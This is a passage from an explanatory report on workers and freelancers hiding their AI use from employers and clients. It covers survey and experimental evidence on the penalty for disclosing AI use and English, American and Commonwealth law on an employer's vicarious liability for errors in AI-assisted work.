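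Monitoring what employees do on their computers doesn't rely on them to report their AI use honestly. Cyberhaven, a data security firm that tracks data movements at hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. Those employees went around their company's systems, but their managers may have known and not minded. Monitoring also misses anything people do on their own phones. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal republished, said employers do not necessarily have evidence of such use.

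Other workers say they are open. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, surveyed 1,006 American office workers in April and May 2026. It reports that 94% used AI and that nearly 80% were entirely transparent about it with managers and peers. In a British poll published in September 2025, only 13% of adults said they openly discussed their AI use with senior staff, according to The Guardian's *UK workers wary of AI despite Starmer’s push to increase uptake* (2025). The countries and dates differ, but the gap probably has more to do with the word "transparent". The analyst in the earlier example could truthfully say that his manager knows he uses a chatbot, and still hand her a 40-claim report without mentioning that the chatbot wrote it.

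All of these surveys count people, but a principal needs to know about pieces of work. Someone who hid AI use once, for an email, counts the same as someone who hides it every week in reports to clients. The questions also didn't establish whether the AI use mattered to the task. The Deloitte question comes closest to the definition of hidden use because it covers what the employer knows. It suggests that between a fifth and a third of British workers use AI without their employer's knowledge, but how much of their work depends on it is unknown.

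### What freelancers tell their clients

Freelancers decide for each client what to say about AI, usually without a company policy to follow. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers about these decisions, surveyed 100 more, and asked 145 clients matching questions. They then showed some of the clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what each policy allowed.

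Of the 41, 16 (39%) mentioned AI only if the client asked, making this the most common practice. Nine (22%) mentioned it with reassurances, for example that they used it only for proofreading and made the final decisions themselves. Eight (20%) decided case by case, five (12%) told clients from the start, and three (7%) would not disclose it. These figures are rough because the group is so small. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the true share who wait to be asked could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half.

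About a quarter of the clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to raise AI use themselves, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. The two groups disagreed less about whether disclosure was needed at all, since 53.8% of freelancers and 40.7% of clients thought it was not. Many clients are therefore content with a freelancer who says nothing, but the freelancer has no way of knowing which ones.

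Most of the undisclosed AI use was not forbidden. Of the clients, 78% said they would permit AI use, while 66% of freelancers believed they were allowed to use it. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that freelancers are mostly defying their clients. Some freelancers inferred permission from the job itself. One said a client who wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks done by the following Wednesday was giving "a clear green light for AI".

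Freelancers also had more faith than clients did in clients' ability to spot AI use. Among freelancers, 63.5% thought clients could recognise it most of the time just by looking at the work, while clients rated their own ability only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. One freelancer who also taught could tell when students used AI, assumed that clients could too, and took their silence as "a silent 'yes'". This reasoning can keep both parties quiet indefinitely, because a client who notices nothing unusual doesn't ask, and the freelancer takes the lack of a question as consent.

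Freelancers and clients also disagreed about which uses of AI were worth mentioning. Freelancers considered drafting emails a minor use, while clients thought it depended on the recipient and counted messages to customers as major. Freelancers tended to consider data analysis minor unless the data were sensitive, but clients considered it major if they had hired the person as a data scientist. All the clients considered coming up with ideas a major task, but many freelancers called it minor when AI helped only with early brainstorming. An honest freelancer who promises to report every major use of AI could therefore still leave out much of what the client wants to know.

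### What workers count as mere efficiency

Van Nuenen and colleagues found a related pattern in their 1,250 interviews. People were much more protective of some aspects of their work than others. The researchers looked for five things that AI can obscure. Two concern identity (whether the words sound like the worker and whether the worker can stand behind the content), and three concern labour (whether the worker was unsure, was paying attention, or put in much effort).

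Where identity was at stake, workers resisted the loss in 344 cases and caused or allowed it in 464. Where labour was at stake, they resisted the loss in 50 cases and caused or allowed it in 822. Workers would check citations or rewrite a chatbot's email to sound like themselves, but few saw any need to preserve the signs of how hard they had worked. One had AI "do all the work" on a database design, and colleagues now come to that person for expertise.

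The researchers counted any practice that let the worker's uncertainty, attention or effort go unseen, such as turning to a chatbot when stuck, so the 822 cases are not all lies. A language model did most of the coding. Its codes agreed reasonably well overall with those of two people who coded 50 of the interviews by hand, but poorly on whether workers could stand behind their content. The contrast between identity and labour also appeared in the human coding.

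Some people planned their concealment. A worker who had moved from manual labour into administration edited AI-written reports to remove filler and unfamiliar words, and sometimes added a grammatical mistake so that colleagues would think a human had written them. The worker explained that people who seem perfect are held to higher standards. A nursery teacher gave an AI system some of their old observations of children and had it write new ones for parents in the same style. The teacher did not tell colleagues, citing "a bit of stigma", and worried that if they ever wrote one themselves, someone would notice the drop in quality.

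In other interviews, the worker hid a lack of knowledge more than a lack of effort. A medical student asked an AI tool questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor, and used it to check a diagnosis and plan before presenting them. The senior doctor then heard a more confident presentation and had less chance to find out what the student didn't understand. This could matter more to a supervisor than not knowing that AI saved time on a report, because part of the supervisor's job is to correct a beginner's mistakes.

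People rarely felt they had to justify letting AI obscure something. Van Nuenen and colleagues examined the reasons given in 207 cases. Workers cited accountability, such as liability or trust, in 93.7% of the cases where they had resisted letting AI obscure something, but in only 20.6% of the cases where they had allowed it. The researchers conclude that saving effort has become normal and that refusing to do so is what needs explaining. People who think this way could sincerely deny in a survey that they hide AI use.

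The interviews are limited evidence of workplace behaviour because an AI system conducted them, the participants came from crowdworker platforms, and nobody checked their stories with an employer. People may tell a machine things they would keep from a manager, so the interviews are good for learning people's reasons but poor for estimating how common each practice is.

### What admitting it costs

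To find out whether workers are right to keep quiet about using AI, and not just why they do, researchers show people the same work with and without an admission that AI helped produce it, and compare how they judge the worker. The difference is the disclosure penalty, meaning the trust, credit or pay that a worker loses by admitting AI use.

Atlassian ran an experiment with 961 full-time American office workers between 30 March and 7 April 2026. All of them read the same email from an imaginary colleague summarising a business proposal, along with a short note on how the colleague had done the work. The note did not mention AI in the control group, and in the other groups it disclosed AI use with varying detail and reasons. Participants who read a disclosure were 24 percentage points less likely than the control group to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a prominent project.

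The company also announced that participants rated the colleague who disclosed AI use as ten times lazier. Such a ratio can sound larger than the change behind it. It would be the same if the share of people who call someone lazy rose from 2% to 20% or from 5% to 50%. The 24-point difference is easier to interpret and closer to what matters in a career.

The design is strong because it compares the two options a worker really has, mentioning AI or keeping quiet. The control group's note said nothing about AI and did not claim that a person had done everything. But the participants judged an imaginary peer from one email, while a manager who has worked with someone for years has much more evidence to judge by.

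*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues. In the second, other participants read descriptions of employees and, as the first group had expected, judged those who got help from AI more harshly than those who got help from elsewhere or none at all.

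In the third experiment, participants acting as managers chose which candidate to hire for a task. Managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who frequently used AI preferred such candidates. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. Admitting AI use can therefore hurt a worker with one manager and help with another, and the worker may not know in advance which kind of manager they have.

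*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust, covering professors, analysts, designers, supervisors, subordinates and investment funds. In all of them, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor admitted using AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when it disclosed AI use in its advertising, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed AI use fell by 20%. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people felt using AI was not a proper way to do the job.

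These experiments all found a penalty for admitting AI use, even though they used different tasks, judges and measures. That makes the penalty hard to dismiss as a product of one company's survey design. Its size in a real career is much less certain, because most of the judges faced no consequences for their judgements and had little else to judge by.

### Being found out

Schilke and Reimann also compared admitting AI use with being exposed by a third party, and found that exposure reduced trust more. A worker who expects to be caught is therefore better off admitting it. One who is unlikely to be caught may still be better off keeping quiet, because admitting AI use reduces trust every time, while the larger loss from exposure happens only if someone finds out.

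In practice, penalties for exposure range from nothing to dismissal. In the PagerDuty survey, more than half of those caught breaking AI rules received informal guidance, and 48% faced formal disciplinary action. Claims Journal reports that Gloucestershire Police, in England, dismissed a member of staff who had used AI against the force's rules and used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. These cases involve broken rules as well as secrecy, so they do not show what the penalty for secrecy alone would have been.

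Freelancers have less protection. Those Hwang and colleagues interviewed thought a client could end a contract or demand a refund over AI use, and most said they would accept either outcome. But none described a direct conflict with a client over AI. One concluded it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission because the advantages of AI "just outweigh the cons so much".

Some people who hide their AI use never learn that they have been caught. The handyman business owner who came to see a designer as just a middleman apparently never confronted her, so she might reasonably have believed that hiding her AI use had not hurt her.

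### Whether an encouraging workplace removes the penalty

The most hopeful evidence comes from the Atlassian experiment, in which participants rated their own team's attitude to AI on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Among those whose teams celebrated AI, the difference in perceived laziness almost disappeared, and they rated the colleague who disclosed AI use as more efficient than the one who did not mention it.

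Atlassian concludes that "culture is the real fix". That conclusion suits a company whose products include AI features, and the experiment does not establish it. Atlassian could randomly assign who read a disclosure, but not where people worked. People who like AI may choose workplaces that celebrate it, or describe their workplaces that way, and they would judge an AI user kindly anywhere. Atlassian notes that such workplaces are concentrated in technology-minded industries and teams. A better test would measure the penalty in the same teams before and after their leaders began to encourage AI.

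The announcement reports that the stigma of laziness nearly vanished, but not that the 24-point difference in recommendations did. A manager might think a subordinate sensible for using AI and still hesitate to give them a prominent job.

Other results suggest that approval reduces the penalty but doesn't eliminate it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure reduced trust even among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, though by less. In Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment, the managers who preferred AI users were those who often used AI themselves, so encouragement from a chief executive may be of little help to someone whose immediate manager avoids AI.

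Workers can reduce the penalty a little by the way they explain their use of AI. In the Atlassian experiment, 45% of participants gave the colleague credit for effort when they read in the note that AI had saved time, and 56% did when they read that it had helped support the team and the client. The share willing to recommend the colleague rose from 43% to 51%. Both explanations still scored well below not mentioning AI.

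### Why people keep quiet

The penalty for admitting AI use gives workers a reason to stay silent, but it may not be why they do. Four explanations recur in the surveys and interviews: fear of judgement, unclear rules, fear of more work or of losing the job, and a belief that there is nothing to tell. Each implies something different about when workers would speak up.

Fear of judgement has the most experimental support as an explanation, since the experiments confirm that people are right to expect judgement. A third of those polled for The Guardian did not tell their bosses about using AI, amid fears that others would question their ability. Close to half saw AI as a tool for people who are not very good at their jobs. Fear does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. If it were, workers should stay quiet mainly where colleagues disapprove of AI, but Hwang and colleagues found that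 fear of a bad reaction was not why most of their freelancers stayed silent, even though a freelancer's income depends on clients' opinions.

Uncertainty about the rules is also common. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56% of workers had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed, and almost one in five did not know if their employer had a policy on generative AI. In the PagerDuty survey, about 29% gave unclear rules as a reason for secrecy, while about 30% cited restrictive policies or the reactions of coworkers. But 86% of respondents said their organisations had AI policies, so having a policy had not been enough to prevent secrecy. 81% believed that leaders followed different standards, which may give staff a reason to ignore rules they understand.

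A clear ban on AI may make people less likely to admit using it. When Hwang and colleagues showed freelancers a policy that prohibited AI, many took the policy as a reason not to mention AI use, because an admission would prove misconduct. Clients who wrote such policies expected people who broke them to say so. Freelancers were much more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, workers in organisations that banned generative AI were also the most likely to report misuse, such as uploading company information to public tools (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). This does not show that bans cause misuse, because an employer may introduce a ban after staff have started misusing AI, and workers can break a rule only if they have one.

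Fear for one's job or workload, by contrast, grows as AI gets better at the work. In Deloitte's British survey, 63% of workers worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Paul Lee, who ran the survey, said workers thought AI could increase their profitability while diminishing their worth. Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, linked younger workers' secrecy to their efforts to keep their jobs. In WalkMe's survey, 51% of workers said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time.

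Approval from colleagues would not remove this fear. A manager who admires a worker for finishing a week's work in a day can still assign five times as much or decide that fewer people are needed. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that a company could cut a team from ten people to three once an AI system had absorbed the team's knowledge. The software developer who hid a 16-minute job from management was open with fellow developers. Van Nuenen and colleagues describe consultants who hid time savings from clients on fixed prices but shared their methods with peers. People ashamed of using AI would probably hide it from their peers too.

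Some people don't disclose their AI use because they believe there is nothing to tell. This explanation is the easiest to overlook, because these people don't feel that they are hiding anything. One freelancer compared disclosing AI use to telling a boss which software one uses to send emails. This may be sincere, but it is also a more flattering reason to give an interviewer than fear. The nursery teacher gave both kinds of reason, mentioning stigma but also arguing that the observations were based on their own language.

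A direct question could help to separate these explanations. A worker who thinks AI use is too ordinary to mention has no reason to deny it when a manager asks, and the 16 freelancers who waited to be asked said they would answer. But their answers were usually general, such as "I used AI to draft ideas", which would not tell the manager in the example that nobody had opened the 40 sources. A worker who keeps quiet for fear of dismissal or a doubled workload has the same reason to lie when asked.

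## When the employer is liable to outsiders

An employer may have to compensate an outsider for an employee's careless use of AI even if nobody else in the firm knew about it. This is vicarious liability, which does not require any fault by the employer. In the 40-claim example, the firm might have to pay even if the manager could prove that she had no reason to suspect a chatbot. The outsider has to show that a human committed a legal wrong, that this person was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong fell within the scope of employment, the range of conduct for which an employer is responsible.

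No reported court decision appears to address whether an employer is liable to an outsider for AI use that an employee hid. Even for AI harm in general, few cases have reached the English courts, according to *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a notice from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court. The notice announced a legal statement by a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, which the law firm Pinsent Masons points out does not bind the courts. In *Who is responsible for AI mistakes?*, Brightmore (2026) finds Australian law just as unsettled. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases, many of them about employees who drove a vehicle, or let someone else drive it, against orders.

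### The client's contract

The client in the example may not need to rely on vicarious liability, because it has a contract with the firm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, expect contracts to be the most important source of liability for AI harm in most commercial settings. Under English law, most contracts for services include an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. The firm makes that promise itself and is still bound by it when it gives the work to an analyst who passes it to a chatbot. If the firm also promised that every figure would come from a published source, the two invented publications break that promise even if everyone was careful. The contract may also limit what the client can recover.

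Vicarious liability matters more to outsiders who have no contract with the firm. They include a lender who relies on a report someone else paid for, a person the report defames, and a patient whose doctor works for a hospital.

### A wrong by a human

A chatbot cannot commit a tort, a wrong that entitles the victim to compensation even without a contract. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the taskforce's reasoning that an AI tool has no legal personality, and so no liability of its own for which an organisation could be vicariously liable. But an organisation can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence in using the tool.

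The outsider therefore has to show that the analyst did something wrong. The analyst submitted 40 claims without opening the sources, although he knew or should have known that chatbots invent references. That is careless whether or not he told anyone about the chatbot. If he also told the client that he had checked every source, he committed the separate wrong of deceit.

When a careless statement causes only financial loss, English courts normally also ask whether the person who made it had taken on responsibility to the claimant for its accuracy. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a managing director was not personally liable for his company's over-optimistic profit forecasts, because he had not personally taken on that responsibility. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer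 for a careless valuation he had signed.

The analyst put his name to the report, as the surveyor did, but the client may have dealt only with the manager. If a court decided that the analyst personally owed the client no duty, the client could not hold the firm liable for a tort by him and would have to rely on the contract or on a duty that the firm itself owed. An outsider who suffers physical injury usually has an easier case, since the duty to avoid injuring people does not depend on anyone vouching for a statement.

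### Employees, contractors and duties that nobody can pass on

The next test is whether the person who used the AI is the firm's employee. American courts often consult the American Law Institute's restatements, which are summaries of the common law by judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent counts as an employee if the principal directs how the agent does the work or has the right to do so.

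A manager who does not know about the chatbot is not controlling how the analyst works, but she still has the right to, because she could have told him to write the report himself. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites the restatement's commentary for the point that an employer keeps this right even if it rarely uses it. Hidden AI use therefore does not turn an employee into a contractor.

English courts ask whether the relationship is employment or akin to it. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations the bank required of job applicants and staff. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account. He had other patients, received a fee for each report and could refuse an examination. By contrast, in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation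 of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the same court found that an unpaid elder's position was akin to employment, because he did work the organisation had assigned to him.

The firm would therefore probably not be vicariously liable for the analyst's carelessness if he were a freelancer with several clients. It might be liable if he worked full-time at the firm's desks under the manager's direction, even if he billed the firm as a freelancer. Ivessa describes a similar distinction between employees and contractors in Australian law. The same question would have arisen about the freelancer who wrote the reading list for King Features if the list had harmed a reader.

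Using a contractor does not always protect an organisation from liability. Some duties are non-delegable, so the organisation can give the task to someone else but is still responsible for how that person does it. In the leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence because the school had taken charge of the child and contracted out part of its own job.

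Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. The same reasoning should apply when a freelance radiologist secretly has a chatbot write a scan report and misses an obvious tumour. The hospital took on the patient's care, so neither the radiologist's freelance status nor the secrecy should give it a defence.

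Non-delegable duties are rare, however. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin mention prisons, care homes and schools as places where they may arise. A firm that sells market reports to companies is unlikely to owe one. Even where one exists, the claimant must normally show that whoever performed the task was negligent.

### Why a ban on AI seldom protects the employer

An employer that has forbidden AI may still be liable when an employee uses it, because an employee who breaks such a rule may still be doing the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the path of a rival company's bus, although his employer had given him a card telling him not to race or obstruct other buses. The employer was liable because the driver had acted in the course of his work and for his employer's purposes. One of the judges, Willes, observed that the law would be futile if an employer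 could escape liability by giving its staff secret instructions.

This reasoning applies well to a ban on AI. Outsiders cannot know what a firm's AI policy is or whether its staff follow it. If the policy were a defence, any firm could escape liability for careless work by banning it, and its customers would bear the losses. A firm that advertises its work as free of AI has an even weaker case, because the advertisement gives customers another reason to rely on its work.

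Under section 7.07, an American employee is within the scope of employment when "performing work assigned by the employer". An employee acts outside that scope only in an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. Even if the analyst used the chatbot to go home early, he meant the report to meet the firm's obligation to its client. The Arizona Supreme Court adopted this test in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), but not all American courts use it. The District of Columbia's highest court confirmed in *Trump v. Carroll* (2023) that it generally follows the previous restatement, whose test includes whether the employee acted at least partly to serve the employer.

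English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee had authority to do that it can fairly count as done in the course of employment. The Supreme Court applied this test in *BXB*, where an elder had raped a member of the congregation, and held that the organisation was not liable because he was not acting as an elder at the time. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against his employer had published payroll data on almost 100,000 colleagues. The supermarket was not liable, even though his job had given him the data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An analyst who uses a chatbot to write an assigned report is acting in much closer connection with his authorised work than either man was.

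*Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. Leonard Lockhart* (1942) is closer to AI use through a private account. Stinson, a carpenter and general handyman for the railway, injured someone while driving his own car to a job, although the railway had forbidden staff to use uninsured private cars for work. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, held the railway liable. The railway had not forbidden Stinson to drive to the job, only to do so in an uninsured car. A firm that lets its staff use a licensed chatbot but forbids private accounts likewise restricts which tool they use without forbidding the task.

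### Bans that do limit the job

Some prohibitions do protect the employer, because they define the job. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus driver asked his conductor to find an engineer to move a bus that was blocking theirs. The conductor, who had never driven a bus, tried to move it himself and crushed the driver between the two vehicles. London Transport had repeatedly told conductors never to drive, and its rule book gave drivers and conductors separate duties. The England and Wales Court of Appeal held that driving was outside the conductor's job and that London Transport was not vicariously liable.

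Lord Justice Megaw reached this conclusion "with some regret". He found it odd that an employer could be liable for an employee who defrauded it but not for one who was trying, however foolishly, to get a bus out on time. He also had to distinguish *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), in which a garage was liable for a worker who had no licence and drove against express orders. Megaw reasoned that anyone would expect a garage hand to move vehicles around, but not a conductor to drive a bus.

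In *Ilkiw v Samuels* (1963), Lord Justice Diplock suggested first asking what the employee's job would have been without the prohibition. He warned against "dissecting the servant's task into its component activities" and preferred to ask, as a jury would, what job the employee was doing. The analyst's job was to produce a sourced report, and it would have been the same without a ban on AI, so the ban concerns how he does the job.

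The answer could be different for a receptionist at a medical practice who uses a chatbot to tell a patient which drug to take, because giving medical advice was never the receptionist's job. Before chatbots, few receptionists could have written a convincing treatment plan, so their employers seldom needed to worry about one. Cases like *Iqbal* may become more important because AI makes it easier for employees to attempt other people's jobs. The practice could still be liable if it had led the patient to believe that the receptionist's advice came from a doctor.

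An employer may also escape liability for work that an employee does entirely for himself. In *Kooragang Investments Pty Ltd v Richardson and Wrench Ltd* (1981), a firm of valuers had told its staff not to work for a certain client, which owed the firm fees. One employee went on valuing property for the client at its offices and, according to the surveyors' information service isurv, typed the results on the firm's headed paper. The Privy Council held that the firm was not liable for his negligence, because the valuations had nothing to do with its business. The claimants had not dealt with him or relied on his authority either.

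An outsider who relies on the employee's position has a better claim. Estates Gazette's *Alliance & Leicester Building Society and others v Edgestop Ltd and others* reports the case of an unqualified employee who gave lenders fraudulent valuations of eight hotels. The High Court held his firm liable on the basis of apparent authority, because the firm's own conduct had made him appear to have authority. If the analyst secretly sold chatbot-written reports to his own customers, the firm would have a good defence against someone who had never heard of it, but a weaker one against one of its existing clients who received the report from his work address.

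### Handing over the wheel

The closest human parallel to hidden AI use is an employee who secretly gets someone else to do the work. In *Ilkiw*, a lorry driver had orders not to let anyone else drive. He let another man move the lorry without asking whether he knew how, and the man injured a worker. The employer was liable because its driver was careless in handing over the lorry. The other man was not its employee, so his carelessness alone would not have made it liable.

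Chief Judge Cardozo (1927), in *Grant v. Knepper*, had explained the same principle for New York. A truck driver let an unlicensed salesman take the wheel while the driver stood on the running board, and the salesman hit a parked car. Cardozo held that a jury could find the driver negligent both in choosing an unskilled substitute and in failing to supervise him. The driver wronged his employer by handing over the wheel, but that did not excuse the employer from liability to the car's owner.

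In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Gillespie Grain Company Limited v. Albina Kuproski* (1934), George Colby paid a man named Wilkie to take turns driving the company's truck, because Colby often felt too tired to drive after late nights and drinking. Wilkie had held a licence for at least ten years and had never had an accident. He approached the top of a hill on the wrong side of the road while Colby sat beside him, looking at Wilkie and Wilkie's wife. The truck collided with an oncoming car, and one of the car's passengers died.

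The company argued that Colby had not been careless in trusting such an experienced driver, and that letting Wilkie drive was outside Colby's job because the company had forbidden it. The court held that Colby still had a duty to watch the road, and that this duty was part of his job even though letting Wilkie drive was not. Colby could have seen the car in time to prevent the crash. The court did not need to decide whether choosing Wilkie was negligent.

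A chatbot that gets 38 claims out of 40 right is more like Wilkie than the salesman. It may be reasonable to let it write a first draft, but the analyst still has to check the result. He read the report only for style, which resembles Colby's attention to his companions. A court that followed the Canadian reasoning could hold the firm liable for that failure without deciding whether using the chatbot was careless in itself.

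An Irish case, *Coogan v Dublin Motor Co*, went the other way. A chauffeur broke his instructions by letting a passenger drive, and the passenger ran someone over. The court held that the employer was not liable because the chauffeur had acted outside the scope of his authority. When the Supreme Court of Canada discussed the case, the judges did not find the decision very helpful, because nothing suggested that the chauffeur had failed to watch the road. He had told the passenger which way to pass a tram and had pulled the emergency brake. On that reading, the employer is not liable if the employee supervised the substitute properly, but the Irish court's stated reason would also apply if the employee did not.

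The vehicle cases differ from the example in timing. Colby was on the spot and could have shouted a warning, whereas a chatbot writes a report too quickly for anyone to usefully watch. But the analyst could have taken as long as he liked to open the sources afterwards, which may make his failure easier to prove than Colby's. The chatbot's speed would help him only if an AI system acted on its own before he could review the result, for instance by sending the report straight to the client.

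### When the employee was careful

These cases leave a gap when the substitute is competent. Cardozo wrote that handing over a job without permission "is not negligence toward the public if the substitute is competent" and the employee supervises properly. He added that the substitute might be more competent than the employee. He thought the result would differ if a competent substitute made a mistake too sudden for the employee to prevent.

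A case in the High Court of Lagos State shows how an employer can avoid liability when its employee was not negligent. An apprentice who was not the company's employee caused an accident with the company's lorry. The judge found that the driver had not been negligent, because he was away and had taken the ignition key with him. The claimant won against the apprentice but not against the driver or the company. If a careful employee relies on a chatbot that makes a mistake, the outsider cannot sue the chatbot as the claimant sued the apprentice.

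Suppose the analyst had checked the report against every source, but the chatbot had misread a complicated table in a way that a competent analyst would also have missed. He would not have been negligent, so the firm would not have been vicariously liable. If a junior researcher at the firm had carelessly misread the same table, the firm would have been liable. Replacing staff with AI can therefore reduce a firm's liability even if the number of errors stays the same.

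The gap is narrower for invented sources. If the analyst had opened 10 of the 40 at random, he would have missed both false claims about 56% of the time. But a court might well decide that checking 10 was not enough, given how widely known the problem is and how little time it takes to look up a publication. As chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, employees will have a better argument that relying on them was reasonable, and more of the remaining errors may fall into the gap.

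New York's highway law had dealt with part of this problem for cars. Cardozo explained that it made an owner liable for the negligence of anyone who used the vehicle with the owner's permission. The truck driver was still "using" the truck when the salesman drove it, so the owner would have been liable even for a sudden mistake by the salesman that the driver could not have prevented. A legislature could pass a similar law for AI, but it could not just copy the wording, because the highway law still required a person to be negligent.

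A company that openly puts a chatbot in front of the public is in a different position. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It replied that he could book first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

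The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. This was direct liability, based on the airline's own fault, so the ruling did not depend on any employee having been careless. *Moffatt* is only a limited guide to the manager's case, because the manager's firm never chose to let a chatbot speak to its client. It does suggest that courts are unlikely to excuse a firm that blames the software.

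### Proposals to treat AI as an agent

Several lawyers have proposed closing the gap by treating an AI system like a member of staff. The American scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an algorithm as a corporation's employee for liability purposes if the corporation controls it and seeks to benefit from it. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner would hold the user of an autonomous program liable for its wrongful decisions as if a human helper had made them. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales went further and raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality.

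The arguments for these proposals resemble those for vicarious liability. A firm that profits from the work can spread the cost of mistakes through its prices or insurance, while the injured outsider cannot. The proposals would also remove a firm's incentive to use AI instead of a person just to avoid liability for errors.

Existing law is a poor fit, however. The restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons to which both parties agree, and its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) argue that current AI agents cannot form a genuine agency relationship, partly because they cannot consent to one and may behave differently when someone repeats or rephrases an instruction. The scholars they cite have therefore often preferred treating AI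 failures as product defects, for which the supplier can be liable without proof of carelessness. Gabison and Xian themselves see a case for negligence and vicarious liability as AI systems become more autonomous and more like a service.

Treating the software as an employee would also require a standard for deciding when its output is wrongful. If the standard were a careful human analyst, an invented publication would always fail it, but the misread table might not. If every error counted, an employer would be liable for mistakes by AI that it would not be liable for if a person had made them. Comparing the software with other AI systems could excuse mistakes that those systems often make too.

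Chang's proposal concerns the company behind the software and does not require the program to be a legal person. It builds on *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit by a man who had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected each time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed some of his discrimination claims against Workday to proceed, on the theory that it was the employers' agent. She found that, on the facts alleged, the software took part in the hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

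An employer cannot see inside Workday's software, so it is hard to say the employer controls it. Chang replies that an employer keeps enough control if it can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Hidden AI use undermines this answer, because the manager cannot switch off or audit a private account she doesn't know about. The theory also makes the supplier liable under employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, but would not automatically make the employer liable for the supplier's mistakes.

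Gabison and Xian's other suggestions rely on ordinary negligence. A principal can be liable for carelessly choosing an AI agent or failing to supervise it. When AI use is hidden, however, the analyst chooses and supervises the agent. His carelessness would be a human wrong of the kind found in *Ilkiw*, so the employer could be vicariously liable without any new theory. But if the analyst was careful, negligence would not make the employer liable either.

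### What the firm counts as knowing

Some claims depend on what the firm knew. Suppose the client's contract requires the firm to report any AI use it knows of, and the manager honestly reports none. The firm could say it did not know about the analyst's AI use, but the analyst knew.

American law generally treats the analyst's knowledge as the firm's, a rule called imputed knowledge. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the rule as covering what an agent learns in the course of the agency relationship. The Restatement limits it to facts that matter to the agent's duties. How the analyst produced the report matters to his job of producing it, so the firm would probably count as knowing about the chatbot. A customer could make the same argument against a company in the position of West Midlands Police, whose chief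 constable denied AI use while a member of staff knew about it.

Under the main exception, as Loewenstein explains, the law does not impute knowledge that an agent acquires through conduct "entirely adverse to the principal". Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, jurors decide whether the agent was acting solely for their own purposes or someone else's. The analyst deceived his manager and saved himself hours of work, but he also gave the firm a report it could sell. Because his purposes were mixed, the exception would probably not apply. It might apply if he had used the chatbot to fabricate figures that benefited a rival.

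Even then, the Ninth Circuit's instruction lets a jury hold the principal liable to someone who dealt with the agent in good faith, if the agent acted within their authority. It makes another exception if the principal approved the conduct or knowingly received a benefit from it. So a firm that discovers the chatbot and keeps the client's fee without telling the client would have trouble relying on its earlier ignorance.

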